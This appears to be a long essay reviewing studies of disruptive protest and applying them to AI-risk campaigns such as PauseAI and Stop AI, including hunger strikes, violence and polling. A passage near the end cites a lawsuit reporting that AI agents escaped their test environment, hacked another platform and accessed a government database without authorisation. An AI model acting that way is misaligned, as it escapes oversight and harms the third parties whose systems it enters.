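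In the animal rights experiment, about 1,100 people read about two groups. The second was always the same moderate group, which held demonstrations with singing and speeches outside factory farms. The first group's demands and tactics varied. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. It either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and doused streets with blood and entrails while some of its activists advocated violence. The researchers varied the demands and tactics independently and at random (a factorial design) so that they could separate the effects of the two.

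In one experiment, radical tactics lowered average support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 and raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. A climate version of the experiment, with about 1,650 people, involved a radical group whose members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate climate group, measured on a different scale, rose from 69.3 to 73.2, and willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions rose from 48.9 to 53.1. The moderates' gain in support was small in both experiments, at about 0.14 standard deviations.

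Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, while radical demands had no clear effect on it. After reading about a violent group, participants rated the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more, although the description of the moderate group had not changed. Simpson and colleagues found no fall in support for climate policy or in willingness to eat less meat.

In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate one gained. A movement therefore benefits only if the moderate group's support matters more, perhaps because that group negotiates with legislators. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up also favoured a positive result, because participants learned about the two groups within minutes of each other. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a petition in June may not realise that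 different groups were behind them. Throwing stones also goes well beyond nonviolent disruption, so the experiments don't establish that a sit-in would produce the same contrast.

Later experiments have had mixed results on whether a radical flank helps moderate groups. The French study looked for a benefit to a more moderate climate group and found none. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two smaller experiments. When 485 people read about a campaign over sustainable food at a British university, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. When 455 people read about an American campaign against fracking, it reduced support for the radicals instead.

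Social Change Lab looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week climbing the gantries over the M25, the motorway that circles London, to stop traffic. The polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample just before and just after the protests, and 1,415 people answered both times. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth the most. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

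The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time, and Social Change Lab accepts that it could explain the overall rise. Its case depends on the link between growing awareness of Just Stop Oil and views of Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies also rose across the sample, which Social Change Lab attributes largely to the summit. If climate news in general had also caused the link, support for these policies should have risen more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most. It rose slightly less among them, if anything, though the difference could be due to chance. This argument is reasonable but doesn't rule out every alternative. Someone who started reading more about environmental groups that month might have learned about both organisations without either affecting her view of the other.

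Supporters of disruption tend to quote the weaker part of this evidence. *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), from Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive protest, credits the wave of protest with 2.02 million additional supporters for Friends of the Earth. That figure is the overall rise in support for the group's goals, from 50.4% to 53.7%, which the summit could also have caused.

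### Attention and votes

To measure how many people hear of a protest, researchers have to follow a real campaign rather than show the protest to everyone in an experiment. In April 2019 the climate group Extinction Rebellion blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, analysed surveys of 832 people before the blockades, 540 of whom answered again during them and 442 afterwards. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 50%.

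Concern about the environment rose slightly over the same period, by about 0.16 standard deviations. Average support for disruptive protest did not clearly change, but opinions on it became more divided. Separate polls suggest that the issue's salience increased much more, with the share of people who named the environment among the country's three most important issues rising from about 17% to about 27%.

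School strikes and a David Attenborough documentary were also drawing attention to the climate that spring. Kenward and Brick think the blockades were mainly responsible for the rise in salience because the timing matched so closely. Their findings call for caution because Extinction Rebellion paid for the research and Kenward took part in the protests, but the data are public and most of the analysis was preregistered.

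The most influential evidence on elections is Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protest in the 1960s. As Mclaren and Walker summarise it, the vote share of the Democrats, the party closer to the civil rights movement's goals, rose in counties near nonviolent protests, while the Republican share rose in counties near protests where protesters started violence. Wasow also argued that news coverage helped the movement when police or vigilantes attacked peaceful protesters. Joly and colleagues did not find that a driver's attack won the Berlin protesters sympathy, but for ethical reasons they kept the violence in their story mild.

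Wasow compares violent protests with nonviolent ones, although people sometimes cite him as evidence against disruption. Many nonviolent civil rights protests, such as sit-ins at segregated lunch counters, were disruptive and illegal. Even violence has not always had the effect he found. Mclaren and Walker also describe research on the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which found that people who lived closer to the riots shifted towards the Democrats and liberal policies, apparently because the riots mobilised voters, particularly African Americans.

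### What the press adds

Few people see a protest in person, so most react to an account of it. Kenward and Brick also analysed an experiment that Extinction Rebellion commissioned in the first two days of the blockades, before most people had seen any coverage. Each of the 1,441 participants watched a BBC news clip, read a Daily Mail article, watched a video of an Extinction Rebellion activist explaining their reasons, or watched an unrelated clip about Shakespeare's house.

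The activist's video raised support for the disruption by about 0.6 standard deviations, much more than the BBC clip did. The Daily Mail article had no clear effect on support. Only the activist's video made people more dissatisfied with the government's climate record. The video increased willingness to take part in activism by just 0.1 standard deviations, and the Daily Mail article reduced it slightly. None of the three changed how concerned people were about the environment.

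The differences may come from the items' format and content rather than from hostile reporting. Kenward and Brick considered both the BBC and Daily Mail items fairly neutral, but the Daily Mail's was the only item that was an article rather than a video. A sympathetic person speaking to the camera for three and a half minutes may be more persuasive than a written report about traffic.

In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) varied the protesters' tactics and the wording of the news report independently. The 1,907 British participants could earn up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers. They then read a news-style report that described climate activists using either moderate or radical tactics, in either neutral or negative language. Finally, they chose how much of their earnings to give to a climate charity.

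After neutral coverage they gave 22.9% on average, and after negative coverage 20.2%. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), so it is suggestive at best. The activists' tactics made even less difference. People gave 22.1% after reading about moderate activists and 20.9% after reading about radical ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Yet on a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the radical behaviour 15 points less acceptable and 11 points less effective than the moderate behaviour. Their disapproval evidently had little effect on how much they gave, although giving to a charity is not the same as supporting the activists or a policy.

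Coverage also affects whether people learn what a protest is about. The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* advises climate activists that when the public sees a protest as legitimate, debate is more likely to focus on the protest's substance than on the conflict.

### Why the findings conflict

Studies nearly always find that disruptive protests lower people's opinion of the protesters, but their findings on support for the cause range from a loss to a gain. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers study protest. In a typical experiment, all participants read the same amount, whether about a march or a blockade. James Ozden, the founder of Social Change Lab, objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that real blockades get far more coverage than real marches. A blockade could therefore help a cause less per viewer but more overall.

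Wider coverage gains supporters for a cause only if the protest wins over more people than it drives away. To use invented numbers, suppose a march wins over 2% of the one million people who hear about it, gaining 20,000 supporters. A blockade that wins over only 0.5% of 20 million people gains 100,000, but if it drives away 0.5% instead, the cause loses 100,000. Experiments disagree about which way the effect goes. The French study compared extreme protest with a control group and found a loss of support for climate policy. If that finding is right, wider coverage makes the loss worse, though it could still raise the issue's salience.

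Reactions to a protest can also change over time. Most experiments ask for people's opinions minutes after they read about a protest, when irritation is fresh. Social Change Lab also surveyed people after animal rights protesters disrupted the Grand National, a British horse race, in 2023. It found an early backlash in attitudes to animals that had faded when it asked again months later. Extinction Rebellion's gains, by contrast, showed no sign of fading in the weeks after its blockades, though Kenward and Brick did not follow people for longer.

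People's existing views of the cause may matter just as much. Joly and colleagues describe an American experiment in which peaceful protest and civil disobedience both raised support for the climate movement, but only among Democrats and independents who accepted that humans are changing the climate. Kenward and Brick cite research suggesting that the public forgives disruption more readily when the authorities seem to be neglecting a problem, and less readily when the cause is progressing through ordinary politics.

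A tactic's popularity can also depend on who uses it. Mannoni cites Italian polling from February 2024 in which 22% supported climate activists and 77% supported farmers who were blocking roads at the time. The comparison is rough because the climate activists had been protesting for longer and had also targeted artworks. Still, such a wide gap suggests many Italians object less to blocked roads than to the people blocking them or their demands.

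### When would a result carry over to AI?

A finding about climate protest is most useful for AI when it concerns the same outcome and a similar action. The prediction that people will think less of activists who block an AI company's entrance meets both conditions, because protesters faced this backlash across many causes and in several countries. Studies of stone-throwing or burning buildings are of little use for predicting reactions to a sit-in, and blocking a motorway is not necessarily like blocking an office. Extinction Rebellion probably damaged its popularity later in 2019 with an action that disproportionately affected poor and ethnic minority Londoners, whereas a protest at a company's door mostly inconveniences its staff. In Nylund's experiments, however, the choice of target made little difference.

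Disruptive climate protests in Germany and Italy did not harm their cause, but this finding is harder to apply to AI. Mannoni suggests that Italians' views on the climate may have hardened so much that no single protest could change them. Most people have had decades to form views on the climate, but only a few years to think about superintelligence. Opinion on AI is also less divided by party, although the gap is growing on the question of extinction. Opinions that are less settled and less tied to a party may be easier to change, so a protest could help or harm an AI campaign more than it would a climate campaign.

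AI risk is also less familiar to the public than climate change. When climate activists block a road, reporters can leave out the science because their audience has heard it before. Someone who first hears of AI extinction risk in a story about arrests may learn that some people are very upset but not much about why. The activist's video in the Extinction Rebellion experiment suggests that a few minutes of direct explanation can make disruption seem more justified, so coverage that leaves out the explanation will probably help AI campaigners less.

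If the public forgives disruption when the authorities seem to be neglecting a problem, AI protesters probably have an advantage, since about two-thirds of Americans say their government has done too little to regulate AI. That advantage could shrink if legislators began to pass the rules that campaigners want.

A positive radical flank effect also requires that people can tell a movement's groups apart. Social Change Lab thinks it works best in large movements where the line between radicals and moderates is clear. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for half a century before Just Stop Oil existed, and British adults were unlikely to confuse the two. Few people could say how PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law, differs from Stop AI, which practises civil disobedience. Until more people can tell them apart, a blockade by Stop AI could make PauseAI look worse instead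 of more reasonable.

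## What happened when AI risk campaigners took to the streets?

PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse, partly because one grew out of the other. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces their history. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023 and held the first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. He took the idea for the group's name from the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who were involved in the group, wanted to practise civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore told Goldman, and in 2024 they started Stop AI. The Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, so the groups that collect signatures and the groups that march are less separate than they look.

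### Small marches and blocked doors

PauseAI's protests started tiny and grew slowly. About 300 people came to its London march in February 2026, then its biggest, and organisers called that a major step forward, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Despite its small numbers, PauseAI made national headlines in Britain with a campaign against Google DeepMind, as Leicht conceded in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Nobody seems to have measured what readers of those headlines concluded.

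Stop AI's members blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* gives two reasons. First, the activists hoped to use the necessity defence, under which a person may commit a crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists have tried this defence with mixed results. If it worked, Stop AI thought it might be free to keep blocking the doors. Second, the group wanted to show worried members of the public that they could act too. The blockades should therefore be judged by whether they made people more willing to act, which no survey has measured. The group also cited a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, but people who share that goal may not approve of a blockade.

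The court case brought Stop AI more attention than the blockades did. In November 2025 a member of its defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, which made national news. A few weeks later Reichstadter was in the county jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

### Two hunger strikes at the same company

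In September 2025, Reichstadter delivered a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing the most advanced AI, and began a fast outside the company's San Francisco office. He inspired Michael Trazzi's week-long fast outside DeepMind in London, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, taking vitamins and electrolytes. UnHerd reported that Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes, but that neither company responded.

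*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how organisations react when people contest their use of AI, also found media reports but no sign of dialogue with Anthropic. It credits the Future of Life Institute's letter with prompting discussion of regulation and safety audits, though the letter didn't produce a pause. This is weak evidence that letters work better than fasts, because the letter had famous signatories and appeared only months after ChatGPT's release, when journalists and politicians were looking for someone to explain AI to them.

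Elliot Callender, 22, began a second hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. Reports published on 27 November disagree about how many days he had been on strike. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, and TechSpot both said it was his third day, while Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, said it was his fifth. Davis's count is correct, because Callender's daily posts began on the 23rd and Pho counted 2 December as the tenth day. The other two articles probably relied on an update from two days earlier.

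Callender's main target is recursive self-improvement, or RSI. He listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. Anthropic itself could end it by putting a notice headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or by stopping AI development and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Other conditions, such as a ratified treaty or an executive order halting RSI in the United States, depend on governments. Unusually for a protester, he would also stop if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if he concluded that his time would be better spent on improving human cognition.

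The strike got part of Callender's argument into the technology press. He wants the product notice to explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would find some of the same steps useful, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. TechSpot explained this accurately, but Davis described it as the idea that AI can reach its goals in unanticipated ways, which is a different claim. Readers' understanding of why Callender was protesting therefore depended on which article they read. The sign beside him in Pho's report reads "Stop Doing Really Stupid Idea", a pun on RSI that few passers-by probably understood.

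Callender expects the strike to work by creating "bad press for Anthropic" if he has to go more than 40 days. The company had not commented when Davis asked. Bad press may not hurt it much, since its stock-market listing was the biggest ever even though its prospectus had warned investors that AI could end humanity. A death outside its office would be more damaging, but Callender says he will stop if his health declines past limits he has set.

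### Threats and attacks

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people", Goldman reported. During an internal dispute, he had allegedly assaulted another of Stop AI's leaders and reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing the following April. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Stop AI later said it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter from the group in 2025.

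Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* highlighted statements in which Kirchner seemed to treat almost anything he did as justified because he believed OpenAI was going to kill every living thing. When someone firebombed Altman's home in April 2026, critics of the movement saw the same pattern. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence.

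Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and arson, according to The Next Web (2026). No court had tested the evidence by July, when a judge was setting the date of his preliminary hearing and new details had emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

He had little contact with the campaign groups. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server in about two years, attended no events and joined no campaigns. Its moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. Stop AI said that he had joined its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

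PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people who have no organisation to join will act alone, with nobody to restrain them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do." The suspect's history fits either side's account. Both groups enforced their rules, as a restraining influence would, but if the charges are true, he still went on to attack somebody. A handful of cases can't show whether he would have been more or less dangerous without the groups.

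Extinction warnings can't explain all the violence. In the same week as the attacks on Altman's home, someone shot at an Indianapolis councilman's house over a proposed data centre, according to *Rising anti-AI sentiment ignites violent attacks against tech leaders, local officials*.

No poll seems to have asked the same people about AI campaigners before and after the firebombing, so it is hard to tell whether the attack damaged the cause. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, found a generational divide in reactions on the internet, but people who post online are rarely typical. The closest poll is CNBC's from August, which asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that 69% did not trust Altman, compared with 70% for Elon Musk and 71%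 for Mark Zuckerberg. If the attack had won Altman much lasting sympathy from young people, they might have trusted him noticeably more than the other two. But without an earlier poll to compare, it is possible that they trusted him even less before the attack.

Opinion about AI itself barely changed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, about as many Americans said AI would do them more harm than good as in its March poll, before the attack. That makes a large and lasting backlash against worrying about AI unlikely, unless the summer's alarming news offset it.

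### Bigger and broader protests

The protests of autumn 2026 were larger and brought in people with other complaints about AI. Irreplaceable, whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and unions, was about two months old when it held its walkout on 20 October. Activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), and asked for a freeze so that the public and Congress could set rules. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, with signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". A local viewer would have learned that people object to AI companies' power and water use, but might not have realised that anyone there feared extinction.

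A month later, protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut. In *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, Katsuyama (2026) described them as AI researchers and community members, a mix that lets the audience hear from both experts and neighbours.

Two marches in London, two weeks apart, followed the same route from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. PauseAI organised the first, on 21 November, to demand a moratorium on advanced AI. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the crowd at about 1,000, which would be more than three times the February turnout. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported only "hundreds" in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Its reporter noted placards calling AI the stupidest way to die and others saying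 it was not too late to regulate.

Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull The Plug, led the second march on 5 December behind giant satirical heads of Musk and Zuckerberg. Hundreds took part, and police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon. One placard read "Stop AI before it stops us", but the organisers raised other concerns. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, public services and environmental damage, and does not mention extinction.

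The narrower of these two marches was at least as large as the broader one, although many campaigners assume that a broad coalition will draw a bigger crowd than a warning about extinction. The comparison doesn't refute that assumption, because the crowd counts are imprecise and PauseAI had been building its following for three years.

### Should there be a mass movement at all?

Anton Leicht thinks the push for a popular movement is serious, well funded and "quite likely to do more harm than good." He warns about "perceived crackpot protesters". Protesters can do damage even if they aren't cranks, as long as the people whom the serious organisations hope to influence see them that way.

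The aftermath of the firebombing shows how such an association can form. Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, reporters wanted to know about a man who had posted on a different PauseAI organisation's chat server. The Future of Life Institute, which had nothing to do with him, condemned the attack the same day (Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026)). Other people's actions took up these organisations' time and attention, but it is much less clear that the organisations lost influence, because nobody has reported that a legislator cancelled a meeting or dropped a bill as a result.

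Leicht also fears that a mass movement would promote misguided proposals, because he expects simplistic slogans to capture it. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, similarly told Transformer that he expects passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem to overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example, and a year later that argument was on a placard outside OpenAI. Whether this counts as capture depends on the alliance's goal. The reason on the placard may not matter if the goal is a freeze, but if the goal is rules aimed at loss of control, legislators could respond by limiting water use and consider the matter closed.

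Elmore's case for public advocacy, which she made in 2023, starts from the opposite worry that if people concerned about AI risk stay quiet, the public will still hear about AI, but from the companies. She also thought it confuses the public when people with these concerns work at those companies, since it isn't intuitive that someone would help build a dangerous technology to protect others from it. She argued that guilt by association becomes less of a danger as an issue grows. When only a few hundred people hold a view, each of them represents it, but nobody judges all environmentalists by one. She repeated this after the attack, telling Goldman that people would find it "not so easy to paint [all of us] with one brush."

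This reply is plausible in the long run, but accepting it means accepting part of Leicht's point about the present, when the movement is still small. Elmore has also conceded that politicians could turn AI risk into a party issue. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, says that this happened to climate change in America and that AI campaigners must avoid it "at all costs". He still prefers public pressure to relying on the companies, because climate campaigners learned from fossil fuel firms not to let an industry set the narrative.

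Trazzi is less concerned with what the public thinks of him. He modeled his hunger strike on Gandhi's fasts. Hunger strikers for the climate have usually addressed governments, but he and Reichstadter addressed companies. Judged by their effect on those companies, the fasts have failed so far, as neither Anthropic nor DeepMind changed course or even replied. Trazzi could argue that the strikes also showed members of the public that they have a voice, which may be true, but it would take a survey or a count of letters to legislators to find out.

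Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab would not choose between these approaches, because she thinks the climate movement shows the value of "strategic and tactical diversity", with some groups trying to change how everyone thinks and others pressing for one local decision or buying shares to vote at company meetings. She thinks a radical flank could help the rest of the movement or tarnish it, particularly by turning violent. The experimental results are mixed enough that either is possible.

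Rogers says, however, that the climate movement can contain so many tactics because nearly everyone in it wants to slow and reverse global heating. AI's critics have no such shared aim. Screenwriters want limits on the use of their work, residents want a data centre built somewhere else, and researchers want to keep control of superintelligence. Rogers thinks regular meetings might produce a common aim. The demand for a freeze may be the first serious candidate, since it brought nurses, climate activists and people afraid of extinction into one event without requiring them to agree on the reasons for it.

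Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, finds hope in the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying Parliament with popular pressure and changed public opinion quickly. But Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807, 20 years after campaigners formed their committee, and full abolition took about another three decades. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long, and may reasonably prefer whichever approach could influence a handful of decision-makers soon. Putting up with some embarrassing allies while the movement grows makes more sense for those who expect the political fight to last decades.

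### Did the protests change anyone's mind?

In 2026, PauseAI's marches grew, a national walkout took place, and most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast. The protests may not explain that concern, because several other events in the same months would have worried people even if nobody had marched.

On 12 November the education fund of Irreplaceable, which organised the walkout, and three other nonprofits sued the leading AI companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. Reports of further incidents followed through September and October, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs chose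 these events to make the companies look reckless, but each made the news independently of the lawsuit. An Anthropic researcher also resigned in September over the risk of extinction, and fears about jobs had been growing for longer.

International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) also reported that over 90% thought guardrails important. It appeared on 2 October, before the walkout, the London marches and Callender's strike, so those events can't have produced its figures. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* describes a Gallup survey that showed a sharp drop in excitement about AI among Gen Z. That survey was released in March 2026, before the firebombing and the largest protests.

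The larger crowds may have been a result of rising concern rather than its cause. People who read in July that AI agents had broken into another company's systems had a new reason to join a march in November.

Polls that show no change after a march are also weak evidence that protest fails. Suppose that coverage of a march reaches 5% of adults and makes one in twenty of them newly worried about AI, which would be a good result for a single march. National concern would then rise by only a quarter of a percentage point, while an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about plus or minus three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, pollsters would need to interview more than 600,000 people before the march and the same number after it. Extinction Rebellion's 2019 blockades were easier to study because half the respondents had heard of the group by the end, and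 no AI protest is known to have come close to that level of awareness.

Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people before and after a march, as Social Change Lab did for the M25 protests, and comparing those who noticed it with those who didn't. Better still, they could choose at random who sees a report of an AI protest. No published study appears to have done this for an AI march, blockade or hunger strike.

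Social Change Lab has come closest to testing how protest affects the reception of AI risk messages. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek donors, it described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who act, and said almost no research existed on how to close it. It planned experiments in Britain and the United States to measure whether people would sign a petition or join a campaign after reading about different harms from AI. Results from a British trial came out in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the trial randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms, and human extinction was the least mobilising, scoring 14 out of 100 for willingness to act. This is direct evidence about AI messages, but the trial varied the harm described, not whether campaigners were marching, blocking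 a door or fasting.

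## Does it matter who gives the warning and how they look?

Campaigners can change their spokesperson far more easily than their demands, so it would help them to know whether a different speaker would persuade more people. Americans clearly trust some speakers on AI more than others, but it is less clear that trusted speakers persuade them more. No published experiment appears to have compared different speakers giving the same extinction warning.

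### Whom Americans say they trust

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025. In it, 69% counted international bodies and AI researchers at universities or nonprofits among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. AI companies and their leaders scored much lower. The institute has an interest in this result because it is itself a nonprofit that works on AI safety. But its finding about the companies fits a later survey by Quinnipiac University Poll, which has no such stake. In September 2026, 74% of its respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot.

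One in five people in the 2025 survey trusted nobody on AI safety. The pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), lists the groups most likely to give that answer, including people who had never used AI (35%), Republican women (31%) and people very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30%). The last group ought to be the campaigners' natural supporters, but a better-chosen spokesperson may do little to gain the trust of the 30% who trusted nobody.

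"AI researchers" is also a broad category, and the public thinks less of AI scientists than of other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked randomly recruited panels of Americans to rate three kinds of scientist on 13 qualities, from 1 to 5. Higher scores are more favourable:

| Quality | AI scientists (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) | Scientists in general (2025) |
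|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

AI scientists came close to the others on competence but fell well behind on trustworthiness and values, which could make it harder for a researcher to warn the public. Their worst score was for unintended consequences, and campaigners make a similar criticism of the people building AI. Respondents who gave them a low score on this may therefore already accept part of the warning. They may also have been picturing an engineer at OpenAI, and might have rated a professor who criticises OpenAI quite differently.

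One advantage AI scientists have over climate scientists is that conservatives distrust them only slightly more than liberals do. On a composite of all 13 qualities, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did. For AI scientists, the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Political ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists, but only 2% for AI scientists. An October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that AI was not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Both surveys predate the alarm of September 2026, so the gap may have grown since.

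### Does a trusted speaker persuade more?

The closest thing to a direct test is about AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, preregistered an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI reduces energy use, and others read that its energy use is comparable to that of whole countries. Each message came from either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read neither message. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

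The bad news lowered the average rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from a news outlet. The good news raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. The source made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one comparison in 28, so one such result among many outcomes is weak evidence that the source matters. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference but the framing of the message did.

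Hovland and Weiss found a much larger source effect, but they compared Oppenheimer with Pravda. Brodeur and colleagues compared two fairly respectable sources, and one of them, a journalist, was reporting what scientists had found and so shared the scientists' authority. Their experiment suggests that campaigners would gain little by replacing one respectable speaker with another, but it can't show that someone protesting with a megaphone would do as well as either.

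The topic matters too. The submarine article suggested that people rely more on the speaker when they can't judge a claim themselves. If so, an experiment on extinction warnings would find a larger source effect than one on electricity use.

A campaigner could also appeal to scientists as a group. In the gateway belief model, people who learn that scientists agree on something first revise their estimate of that agreement, then their own beliefs, and finally their support for action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments based on this model. Messages about scientific consensus made people perceive more agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Through those steps, the messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness.

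Those experiments concerned AI's benefits, and a campaigner could not honestly use the same method for extinction, because the experts disagree. Most academic and industry experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger, so an accurate message about expert opinion might even help the campaigner's opponents. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement worked around this problem by listing eminent people who were worried. A long list of signatories shows that the worry is respectable, but not how many equally eminent people would have refused to sign.

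*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a talk and two-sided conversation in Harvard's science book series. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates the most. Harvard's name may have contributed, but everyone attended the same event, so the effect of the name can't be separated from the effect of the arguments. The starting estimate of 50% also suggests that people who go to an evening talk on AI risk are unusual.

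### Warnings from people with something to gain

The speakers with the most inside knowledge of AI often have money or status at stake. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had helped train models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios covered the extinction risk estimate his colleague Evan Hubinger gave days later.

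Within a few weeks, critics on the left had called the warnings an advertisement. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that insiders who talk of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) made a similar case in Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story the AI industry had imposed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

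While some critics saw the warnings as a way to sell AI, critics on the right suspected an attempt to seize control of it. Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asked whether the warnings were an excuse for global control, and Welborn (2026), in *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, asked who was behind them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump claim safety campaigners promote regulation that would favour Anthropic.

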